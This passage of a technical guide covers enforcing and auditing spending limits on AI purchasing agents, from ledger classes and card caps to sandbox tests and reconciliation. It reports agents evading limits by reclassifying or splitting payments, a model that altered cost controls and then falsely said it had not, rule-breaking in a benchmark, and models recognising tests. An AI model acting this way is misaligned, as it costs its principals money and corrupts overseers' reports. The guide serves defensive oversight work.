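Under this rule, the agent's description can raise the count but can't lower it without support from the other sources. If deposits have a separate allowance, a payment should come out of the main limit unless every source identifies it as a deposit. The rule fails when all the sources share an error, for instance when a seller writes "deposit" on an invoice for goods, so a person needs to read the terms of large deposits.

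Any later change of class needs approval from someone other than the agent. Suppose the agent has $500 left to spend on 28 June and asks to reclassify a $3,000 purchase from earlier that month as an internal transfer. If the team agrees, the agent will have $3,500 to spend. The approver should first find the $3,000 on the receiving account's statement, and the old class should apply until then. The ledger should keep the original entry and add a correction with the approver's name and the reason. Requests late in the month need extra care, since Fan and colleagues found that companies shifted more costs in the last quarter of the year.

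The register of sellers and accounts needs even stricter protection, because one edit can affect every later payment. Fireblocks, which provides digital wallets to companies, recommends that two approvers sign off on any change to the rules that govern agents' spending.

An agent can also influence a transaction's class without asking to change it. An agent with a Ramp card chooses among the funds available to the user it works for, then follows that fund's spending limit, approval policy and accounting defaults. If the funds have different defaults, the choice can affect the purchase's classification. A team can avoid this by giving the agent access to only one fund, or by setting a total spending limit across all of them.

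### A limit on the need instead of the payment

US government purchase cards have a limit on each purchase, and cardholders could avoid it by dividing an order. *Split Purchases*, a section of the US Army's purchasing rules, forbids them to break up a known requirement to stay within the limit. The requirement is the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. It remains a single requirement even if the cardholder buys similar items from several sellers, or if several cardholders under the same supervisor share the purchases. For a monthly service, the requirement is the known yearly total.

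The rule allows purchases for separate needs. If a cardholder receives a $6,000 request on Monday, orders the items, and then receives a $5,000 request from the same customer on Wednesday, the second order is not a split because the cardholder didn't know about the second request on Monday.

The same approach would prevent an agent from avoiding a $2,500 approval threshold by making three payments of $2,000. If the agent's instructions or plans showed at the first payment that the job required all three, the full $6,000 counts toward the threshold. A team can check this more easily for an agent than for a person, because it can keep timestamped logs of the agent's instructions and plans. The Army's definition covers only intentional splitting, but software can add up the payments without determining why the agent split them.

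A limit on each need also helps against reclassification. For a need j with an approved amount Nⱼ, the rule is

sum of all payments and open commitments for need j ≤ Nⱼ

Suppose the team approves $3,000 of computing for an experiment. The cost counts toward that $3,000 whether the agent pays by card, tops up a credit balance or passes the work to a sub-agent, because the spending calculation doesn't use the transaction class.

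Someone still has to decide which need each payment serves. An agent that made this decision could divide one need into three or charge a purchase to a need with money left over. The person requesting the work should therefore define the need and decide how much can be spent on it before the agent starts. This is difficult for open-ended jobs, such as keeping a laboratory supplied, and many small needs could add up to more than the team can afford, so the monthly limit has to stay in place.

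AP2 lets a user tie a payment permission to a specific list of items. In the current version, a single order has to cover the whole list. The designers say any future support for multiple orders will have to prevent duplicates.

### Choosing where to enforce the limit

A correctly classified payment can still exceed the limit if no check blocks it. A team can put this check in five places, and each placement covers different payments.

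| Place of the check | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Some accidental overspending | Any payment that the agent makes despite the instruction |
| The agent's own code | Payments that go through that code | Other ways to pay, and changes to the code |
| A gateway | Requests from any agent that has to use the gateway | Requests that go around it |
| The card issuer or wallet provider | Payments from that card or wallet, whatever the agent's records say | Unpaid orders, other accounts and the purpose of a payment |
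| A prefunded balance | Cash payments larger than the balance | Debts, and spending from money that comes in later |

### What happens when the agent knows its budget

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam et al., 2026) tests whether telling a coding agent its budget changes what it does. In the main experiment, a language model had up to ten attempts to repair each of 136 faulty Python programs. The budget was 1,532 tokens per program, enough for about two attempts. The researchers ran each repair task four times under each of five conditions, giving 544 runs per condition.

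In three of the five conditions, software enforced the budget. Before each call to the model, it added up the tokens already used, the next request and 512 tokens for the reply, and ended the run if the total was over the cap. The prompt stated the budget in two conditions. Another condition used a placebo sentence of similar length, which said only that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

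| Extra sentence in the prompt | Cap enforced | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Stating the budget without enforcing it reduced average use by only 8%, to about six times the stated amount. Enforcing it reduced average use by about 94%, but also lowered the share of programs repaired by 20 percentage points.

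The placebo result changes how to read the last three rows. With the cap enforced, telling agents the budget raised the share of programs they repaired by 4.4 points over adding no sentence, while the placebo raised it by 7.2 points. Compared with the placebo, announcing the budget lowered the rate by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 higher. Under a tighter cap, the announcement lowered it by 4.2 points, and that interval just excluded zero. A running countdown of the remaining tokens didn't help, and neither did three other wordings.

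Nabi and colleagues used small open models, far behind the best models of late 2026, and the repairs involved single functions. About a quarter of the runs without a cap reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, so token use might have been higher without that ceiling. They tested only one placebo sentence, and its mention of evaluation might have affected the agents.

The experiment is better evidence against relying on an agent to keep to a stated budget than against stating the budget. Agents find it hard to estimate how many tokens they will use, and Nabi and colleagues suggest that telling an agent its limit could be more useful when the agent can count its usage exactly. Prices in dollars are closer to that case. An agent that knows it has $400 left can choose a cheaper flight instead of trying to book one for $600.

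The experiment also could not test whether disclosure encourages reclassification, because the agents had only one resource and no other way to pay. It is sensible to tell the agent its limit, how much of it is left and how to report a blocked task, but to enforce the limit as if the agent knew none of this. If a limit works only while the agent doesn't know which classes count, the team should correct the class weights, since the agent may learn them from which payments go through.

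### Limits outside the agent's code

A counter in the agent's own code can enforce a limit, as Khan's tests showed, but only while the agent has no other way to pay and nobody tampers with the code. Fireblocks puts the limits for its x402 agent in policy rules outside the agent's code. The code has no cap on single payments or on the total for a period. The agent can decline a payment when the wallet's balance is too low, but otherwise pays whatever the seller asks unless a policy rule forbids it.

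Fireblocks applies these policy rules when the agent asks it to sign a payment. The agent never holds the signing keys, so the rules still apply if an attacker takes over the computer it runs on. A company can cap each payment and the total per hour or day, restrict the recipients, and require a person to approve large amounts. Fireblocks recommends keeping a list of permitted sellers in the agent's own software as an additional safeguard.

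The Fireblocks guide does not mention refunds or holds, or specify whether a signed payment that never settles still counts toward the limit. A team's own ledger should keep counting it until the permission to collect the money expires. Fireblocks prefers payments of an exact amount to payments "up to" a maximum, and exact amounts are also easier to budget for. If the agent makes an "up to" payment, the ledger should reserve the maximum, as it would for a hotel hold.

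### A gateway for model fees

Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a gateway, a server that an agent's requests to language models have to pass through. The gateway calculates the cost of each request and blocks further requests once spending reaches the limit. It records the cost only after a request has finished, so simultaneous requests can exceed the limit, as in Khan's test without reservations. With a $100 limit and $99.90 already spent, 200 simultaneous requests at 5 cents each could bring the total to $109.90. This overrun is small for model fees, but the same rule applied to larger purchases could cost a team thousands of dollars.

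The costs are estimates based on token counts and list prices, so the provider's bill may differ. Cloudflare doesn't explain how refunds, holds or transfers affect the total. The omission matters little for per-request fees, but it means a team can't simply apply the same limit to purchases.

A team can set a separate spending budget in the gateway for each value of a request label, such as the agent's name. If the agent's program supplies the name, a change can give the agent a new budget, even if the name changed by accident after a restart. When a team uses Cloudflare's login service, the gateway itself adds the authenticated user's ID, which is a safer label for separating budgets. The team can also cap total spending with another rule that doesn't use labels.

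Cloudflare also lets a team switch to a cheaper model when the budget for the main one runs out. This keeps the agent working, but a limit on the main model doesn't cover the fees for its replacement, so the team needs a limit that covers both.

### Budgets in the Agent Payments Protocol

In AP2, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs a permission in advance. It can restrict the sellers, the dates, the amount of each payment and the total. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives the rule for checking the total. The checking software adds the new amount to those it has already approved under the same permission, and approves the payment only if the sum is within the budget. After approving the payment, it adds the amount to the running total.

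The budget rule does not mention refunds or holds. Read literally, it counts gross spending, starting when each payment is approved. If a user allows $1,000 and the agent buys and returns a $600 instrument, the agent has $400 left until the user signs a new permission. This is safe but sometimes inconvenient. A hotel payment approved at $1,100 would count as $1,100 even if the final charge was $960, and the rule doesn't cover a final charge above the approved amount. An Internet-Draft on the website of the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes a way to connect AP2 to another protocol and leaves refunds and settlement to the shop's software and the payment system. Internet-Drafts are working documents with no official standing, but this one suggests that teams will have to look outside AP2 for refund rules.

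The current version of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover passing a permission from one agent to another, so a team whose agents share a budget needs its own conservation rule.

The protection against simultaneous purchases is also limited. The agent's software must not approve overlapping purchases under one permission, but the companies that check the payments can choose whether to reject them. The team should find out whether its provider reserves the amount of each purchase before approving the next one.

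Mixed units can also cause errors. AP2 expresses payment amounts in cents, while its example budget is in dollars. The description of the range for single payments specifies cents, but the accompanying example appears to be in dollars. Software that read a maximum of 20,000 cents as $20,000 would allow payments 100 times too large. Storing the unit with every amount prevents this.

In early 2026, Mao and colleagues described AP2 as a proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. Google has since released version 0.2 and handed further standardization to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. For now, AP2's rules are better evidence of how designers think about agent budgets than of how well such budgets work.

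### Cards for agents

A card issuer can enforce a limit without trusting the agent's account of a purchase. According to Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents*, when an agent presents its card, the issuer checks the size of the payment, total spending, the seller's category, the number of recent transactions and the region, and declines the payment if any check fails. An agent can't avoid the spending limit by describing equipment as a deposit, because the payment counts toward the total either way.

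The agent should have its own card. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank is blocking agents that shop with card details customers have given them. A shared card also makes the team's records less reliable, because the issuer's total combines the agent's purchases with the person's. Ramp's product shows each agent purchase as an ordinary transaction on the linked fund, and an audit log attributes it to the agent.

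Limits on individual cards are not enough if the agent can create new cards. Bacudo (2026), in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*, describes a service that lets approved agents create virtual cards under a company's existing payment controls. Each new card can bring its own limit, as a new account does, so the team also has to cap the total across all cards. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers controls for a single card or for the cardholder, and a cardholder limit can cap that total.

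The total may still leave out some types of transactions. In Wise's *Spend Limits*, a cardholder's limit applies across all of that person's cards but can cover only purchases, not cash withdrawals. A team that relies on such a limit needs either a separate control for every other type of transaction the card allows or a card that allows only purchases.

Subscriptions can also fall outside the limit when the agent's card can't pay for them. Ramp's agent cards don't support charges that a seller initiates, which affects subscriptions, recurring bills and AI services that charge by use. This prevents surprise renewals on the card, but if the team pays for these services from another account, that spending has to count toward the same limit.

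Stripe lets a business approve or decline each transaction, so a team can use its own ledger to decide. Stripe also provides records of refunds and partly collected charges, and the ledger can apply the rules for refunds and holds to them. *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Mercury has put budgets, expense policies and accounting into one dashboard. This may make it easier to classify a transaction from its payment record. Before relying on any of these cards' limits, a team should ask the issuer whether the limit counts the hold or the final charge, and whether a refund restores room under it.

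### Prefunded balances

Putting a fixed amount in the agent's account is a simple way to limit cash payments. Fireblocks describes the wallet's balance as a hard ceiling and recommends keeping it small, so that less is at risk if an attacker gains control. This limit works however a transaction is classified, because paying a deposit reduces the balance as much as making a purchase does.

Topping up the account raises the total the agent can spend. If a team restores the balance to $2,000 at the start of each of 22 working days, the agent can spend $44,000 in a month. Fireblocks therefore recommends combining scheduled top-ups with a cap on spending per period. The top-ups should also have a monthly limit, and the agent shouldn't be able to request them without approval.

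Incoming money has the same effect. A refund paid into the account lets the agent spend that amount again, so the balance works like a net limit and permits the repeated buying and returning described earlier. A transfer from another team also raises the balance. Sending refunds and other receipts to an account the agent can't use solves both problems. The team can then release the money under its usual rules.

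A prefunded balance can't stop an agent from taking on debt. An agent with $500 in its account can still order $4,000 of supplies on a 30-day invoice if the seller offers credit. Like any other cash limit, the balance therefore needs to be combined with a ban on buying on credit, unless the ledger also sets aside money for commitments.

### Combining the checks

The research team could reasonably combine a ledger that reserves commitments, a $10,000 limit across all the agent's cards, and a prefunded account that receives no refunds. If the ledger wrongly classified a $3,000 card purchase as an internal transfer with zero weight, the ledger alone would allow $13,000 of spending, but the card issuer would still cap card spending at $10,000.

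This works because the issuer doesn't use the ledger's classes. If both checks took the class from the agent's description, the same false entry would pass both. The team should therefore find out where each check gets its information before relying on one to catch what the other misses.

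## Testing the limit and auditing its records

Before an agent spends anything, a team can check that the ledger applies the rules as written. These tests don't need an AI model, so the team can easily repeat them after every software change.

### Testing the rules without an agent

Each test enters a transaction and compares the change in headroom with the expected figure. The table assumes a gross monthly limit that counts commitments, and it has at least one case for each transaction class.

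| Class | First event | Change in June headroom | Second event | Change in June headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $500 order | −$500 | Team pays the bill | $0 |
| Hold | Hotel holds $1,100 | −$1,100 | Final charge is $960 | +$140 |
| Deposit | Agent pays $2,000 | −$2,000 | Venue returns it | $0 |
| Escrow | Agent funds $3,000 | −$3,000 | Seller receives it | $0 |
| Prepayment | Agent buys $3,000 of credit | −$3,000 | Agent uses $1,000 of it | $0 |
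| Refund | Agent returns a $1,500 purchase from May | $0 | Refund arrives in June | $0 |
| Transfer to an account in the same count | $2,500 moves | $0 | Agent spends $2,000 from it | −$2,000 |
| Transfer to an unknown account | $2,500 moves | −$2,500 | Someone spends $2,000 from it | $0 |
| Sub-agent's allotment | Parent allots $3,000 | −$3,000 | Sub-agent returns $800 | +$800 |

A ledger that ignores deposits fails the third case. Any figure other than zero in the last column means that the ledger counts the same money twice or restores headroom too early. The limit on outstanding money needs its own expected figures.

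Someone should work out these figures from the written rule, not from what the software does. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a rule that a time reserve must be less than half the total time. They wrote their test from the code instead, so for a 60-second total it gave exactly 30 seconds as the correct reserve, which breaks the rule. The test passed, and they found the error only when a reviewer tried a range of values.

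One case per class will also miss errors that depend on the order of events. Sharma (2026), in *HoldSpec*, planted errors in a simulated payment provider to see which tests found them. Of 61 detectable errors, a typical hand-written set of eight to ten tests found 69%. Random sequences of calls found 56%, or 67% with ten times as many calls. Tests generated automatically from a formal model of the rules found all 61, but this was almost guaranteed, because the same model determined which errors were detectable. The hand-written tests caught errors on common paths but tended to miss those that appeared only after the system had reached an unusual state.

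For the hotel booking, unusual states include a charge in two parts, a charge above the hold, and a hold that expires before the charge. Sharma found that at the payment providers Stripe and Adyen, a hold that the seller cancelled has the same status as one that expired. A ledger that returned the $1,100 whenever a hold had this status could free the money while the team still owed it for the room. The providers' rules also differ, so a team should repeat its tests for each provider it depends on. For some online Visa payments, a hold lasts seven days at Stripe and ten at Adyen, according to their documentation.

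Several other cases deserve tests of their own:

- **Late refunds.** If the team lets refunds restore headroom, a $1,540 refund in June for a $1,500 purchase in May should lower May's count by $1,500 and leave June's alone.
- **Negative amounts.** The ledger should reject a purchase of −$500. The ledger built by Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*, also rejects amounts that aren't whole numbers or are too large for its database. It checks only new entries, so a team that adds such a rule also has to search its old ones.
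- **Simultaneous requests.** With $1,000 of headroom, two $600 requests at the same moment should produce one approval. The amounts have to exceed the headroom together, since Khan's faulty counter worked whenever the budget covered every call. If there are also daily and weekly limits, as in Wang's protocol, each needs a turn as the one about to run out.
- **Lost replies.** The tester stops the software just after it sends a payment. When it restarts, the reservation should still be there and the software should not pay again. *Agent libOS*, a system for running agents, has a suitable rule: *Agent libOS* (2026) releases a reservation only if the operation certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement.
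- **A change of period.** An order placed on 30 June and billed on 2 July should reduce June's headroom and leave July's unchanged.

Errors with simultaneous requests may appear only when two processes overlap at a particular point, so the test should pause one of them there. Nandi and colleagues found a fault like this in their own service with concurrent tests. One process read that a payment was still pending and paused. Another recorded the final outcome, and then the first applied its outdated reading. The service treated the two reports as a conflict and could never close the accounts. Locking the record during each reading and update fixed this in all 84 of their concurrent tests.

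### Deleting the enforcement

A test can pass without checking the rule it was written for. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest asking about each limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If no test would fail, the limit may exist only in the settings.

They learned this from their own software, which runs agents in repeated attempts called loops. All 69 loops in their catalogue had a declared maximum running time. The software validated and displayed this limit, but checked it against the clock only before each attempt. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default stopped it. A spending limit would have the same fault if the software checked it only once, before a job that involved several payments.

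Enforcing the time limit exposed another error. In 65 of the 69 loops, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one attempt. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a demonstration program that finished in about 0.4 seconds. Similarly, a team that tests a $10,000 limit with a few $20 purchases will never reach it. Bhardwaj and colleagues now test the enforcement with a run limited to two seconds. If someone removes the enforcement, the run lasts 60.1 seconds and the test fails.

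To apply this to a spending limit, the team deletes one rule at a time in a copy of the software. It might set the weight of deposits to zero, remove the lock on simultaneous requests, or return a reservation to the budget when a reply times out. Each change should make a specific test fail. Zhu and Wang put the timeout error into a copy of their protocol, and their checks detected it. The team should switch off its other controls for these tests, because a card issuer's cap could decline a payment that the ledger had approved, which would hide the ledger's error.

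Some tests pass because they have nothing to check. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 such tests in their software. Three were security tests that still passed after the researchers had removed all the tools they were supposed to inspect. A test that checks whether every deposit in the ledger has weight 1 will pass if the ledger contains no deposits, so it should first confirm that there is at least one.

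A clean result is also weak evidence that checks will catch new kinds of error. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the faults in their checks, the checks caught all 171 pieces of deliberately ruined work. When they then ruined the work in a different way, by removing the content but keeping the structure, the checks missed 14 of 60 pieces. A team whose tests catch every planted error should therefore plant some of a different kind.

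### Testing the agent in a sandbox

Measuring how often an agent would use a gap requires a sandbox, a closed copy of the agent's working environment where payments move no real money. Suppose the agent's job is to obtain $3,000 of cloud computing. It can buy the computing directly, ask for more money, or top up a credit balance. The team varies the headroom between $5,000 and $1,000, and whether top-ups count toward the limit. When headroom is short, a request for more money sometimes succeeds and sometimes gets no answer before the deadline.

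These comparisons help distinguish reclassification from an ordinary preference for credit. If top-ups don't count towards the limit and the agent chooses them in 10% of runs with ample headroom but in 40% of runs with too little, a supplier's discount can't explain the increase. The versions in which top-ups do count show whether the agent still tries one after a refusal. Top-ups should be exempt from the limit only in the sandbox, and the live ledger should always count them.

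The prompt should describe the job without hinting at the top-up. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put the policies, deadlines and tools in files that the agent found as it worked. The agent also needs an honest way to stop, or obeying the limit will count as failure. When they added a reporting tool, 14 of 18 runs ended with an accepted report and no shortcut.

The score should come from account records, because an agent's own report can be false. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro modified the cost controls and then wrote that it had avoided bypassing them. Checking only the final balances can also miss violations. In an experiment with the *Concordat* library, airline agents had to obtain a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking. In one set of runs, an agent without the library's controls broke this rule in 13 tasks, but the benchmark still gave it full marks on eight of them because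 the bookings ended up as expected.

The records therefore have to preserve each step. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment authorization, separately records the agent's request, the policy decision, whether the payment succeeded and whether the recipient was on the approved list. If an agent requests a forbidden top-up and the software refuses it, the agent has failed the test but the limit has worked, and a single success rate would not show both results.

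Payments also have to match what the agent received. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) compares each settled payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's expense report. In one task with a budget of $0.024, a seller asked for a second payment for a filing that the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again and spent $0.013 in total, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the filing elsewhere and spent $0.022. Sonnet 5.5 failed the task, but checking only total spending against the budget would have passed both models. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also judges financial agents by changes in a database and its audit trail instead of by their answers.

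A person should still read the runs that the program marks as failures. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' program appears to have misclassified commands that only read a file as attempts to change it. Running the tests is cheaper than this review, and they estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost about $300.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent never uses the gap in 60 runs. If its true rate of doing so is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting the chance to 5% gives p = 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be almost 5%. In general, the upper bound after n runs without a failure is

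p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The paper warns against assuming that an operation is safe because nobody has yet had a complication.

A team needs about 300 clean runs to lower the upper bound to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how often the limit blocks a payment. If the live limit blocks 40 payments a month, at a 5% rate the agent would use a gap about twice a month.

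Only runs in which the agent had a reason to use the gap should count towards n. If the agent had ample room under the limit in half of the 60 runs, n is 30 and the bound is about 10%. The runs should also cover different suppliers and jobs, but then the result applies to the mix as a whole. With ten runs in each of six situations, the rate in any one of them could still be as high as 26%. A new model, prompt or payment tool can change the agent's behaviour, so the count starts again with each one.

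### Agents that recognise a test

The formula assumes that the agent behaves the same way in live use as in the sandbox, which may be wrong if it recognises the sandbox. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did best. The strongest was Claude Opus 4.6, so current models may be better still. But the researchers asked the models directly, and an agent making a purchase may never consider whether it is being tested.

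Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found little effect when models mentioned a test in their reasoning, and another in which such mentions made a model refuse more requests. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. The difference may have arisen because some tasks looked both more artificial and more dangerous. In another run, a model suspected a test, guessed that it was supposed to follow the operator's instruction, and did so.

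A test result can be unusable if the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A purchasing team can make its sandbox more realistic by using copies of past orders, ordinary supplier names and the same instructions as in live use. It can also search the agent's readable reasoning for mentions of a test, although an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. The most useful check is to compare sandbox results with the live log. If 2% of refusals in the sandbox lead to an attempted top-up, but 15% do in live use, the team should rely on the live figure. Tests of the ledger alone don't depend on whether the agent recognises a test, which is a good reason to close known gaps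 instead of relying on an agent's good record.

### Reconciling the statements

Once the agent is spending real money, the team should regularly compare bank and wallet statements with counted spending and explain every difference. In June, for example, the agent's expense-based ledger showed $6,000, while the team's main account paid out $20,500, including the transfer to the sub-agent, and the sub-agent's wallet paid out $2,000.

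| Reconciliation for June | Difference | Remaining total |
|---|---|---|
| Payments out on both statements | | $22,500 |
| Transfer that arrived in the sub-agent's wallet | −$2,500 | $20,000 |
| Unused part of the yearly subscription | −$5,500 | $14,500 |
| Escrow | −$3,000 | $11,500 |
| Refundable deposit | −$2,000 | $9,500 |
| Sub-agent's purchases, missing from the agent's ledger | −$2,000 | $7,500 |
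| Refund of a May purchase | −$1,500 | $6,000 |

The figures agree to the dollar and every explanation is true, but only the $2,500 transfer is a good reason to count less against the spending limit than the statements show. The other five lines reduced the count by $14,000. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the evidence supports each line and whether that line should reduce the amount counted against the limit.

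A ledger that counts commitments would show $24,500 for the same month. Subtracting the unpaid $4,000 order and the sub-agent's unspent $500 gives $20,000, the amount paid to outsiders. An auditor can check these two amounts against the supplier's order confirmation and the wallet balance.

Totals can agree even when individual entries are wrong, so each payment on a statement should match one ledger entry. For virtual cards and other payment permissions, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) similarly requires every spending limit the provider has issued to have a ledger entry and every charge to stay within its limit. A team can ask its provider for a list of the agent's cards and look for any missing from the ledger.

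The records must also separate payments from refused requests. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, a run that used all 10 permitted attempts had 11 rows in its log, because the last row recorded the stop. Someone who counted rows would conclude that the run had exceeded its limit by 10%.

Reconciliation can't find a payment from an account that nobody included. Nandi and colleagues simulated two runs in which the payment service had identical records of known payments, but the provider collected 200 cents in one run and 300 in the other because an extra payment had bypassed the service. To look for such payments, the team should ask banks and card issuers to list every account in its name, and compare deliveries with payments. If equipment arrives and no statement contains a payment for it, the team may have an unpaid bill or an account it doesn't know about.

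### Warning signs

Some patterns justify a closer look even when the statements reconcile. All of them can have innocent causes.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Uncounted classes grow as the limit nears | Suppliers renew credit at the end of the month | Look for a refused purchase from the same supplier shortly before, and compare months with ample headroom |
| Deposits stay open for a long time | The event or project has not finished | Read the return date in the contract and ask the holder to confirm the balance |
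| Refunds bunch at the end of a period | The seller processes refunds once a month | Compare the dates of the returns, and see whether the agent soon bought the same goods again |
| Someone changes a transaction's class after the event | The invoice arrived late | Find out who asked and how much headroom was left, then check the invoice or the receiving account |

The team has to check when individual transactions happened as well as the monthly totals. The supplier's renewal dates may explain a rise in top-ups from $400 in the first week to $2,900 in the last, but they would not explain why most of the top-ups came within minutes of a refusal.

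Changes of class are harder to interpret. If a ledger counts unknown payments in full, most of its corrections will be to payments it first counted too heavily, so nearly all of the changes will increase headroom even if every change is legitimate. The evidence for each change is therefore more informative than whether it increases or reduces headroom.

### When the audit finds something

The first step is to freeze spending, and pausing the agent may not be enough. Nandi and colleagues describe a business that pauses its agent after a $200 hotel payment gets no reply. The payment may already have gone through, or may still go through minutes later. The payment service therefore has to apply the freeze. It stops issuing permissions, then tracks each one it has already issued until the provider confirms that the permission has led to a payment or no longer can. A timeout or a cancellation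 request does not count as confirmation. Nandi and colleagues proved that this procedure accounts for every payment and prevents further ones, provided that all payments go through the service and the provider reports outcomes truthfully.

The team should save the logs before it changes anything. If the problem affects only one class of transactions, blocking that class may be enough, and a person can make urgent payments in the meantime.

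Next, the team corrects the count. Suppose June's counted spending is $9,000 and the audit finds a $3,000 top-up left out of the ledger. The corrected total is $12,000, so headroom is −$2,000 and the agent can't spend more in June. The team records this as a correction beside the original entry, as it would for a change of class. July still starts with $10,000, but any unused credit counts towards the limit on outstanding money. The team should also recalculate spending for earlier months and for any other agent under the same rule.

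The team first writes a test that reproduces the gap and confirms that the test fails. It then changes the rule until the test passes, and looks for the same fault elsewhere. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired a check that accepted documents with headings and no text beneath them, but three similar checks still had the fault, which a later experiment exposed. After repairing the rule for top-ups, a team should therefore also test gift cards, store credit and escrow.

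The team should judge the agent only after repairing the rule, because judging the agent takes longest and another agent could use the same gap in the meantime. The log will show whether the limit had just refused a purchase, what the agent's instructions were and who chose the class. If the accounting software chose the class by default and the agent topped up early in the month to get a discount, the agent probably did nothing wrong.

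If it is unclear why the agent tops up, the team can run it repeatedly from the same starting point in the sandbox, first counting top-ups toward the limit and then not counting them. An agent that tops up mainly after refusals, and does so less when top-ups count, is probably responding to the gap. The team could then give it fewer ways to pay or use a different model. If the agent tops up equally often whether or not top-ups count, the team should look for another cause, such as the supplier's prices or the wording of the instructions.
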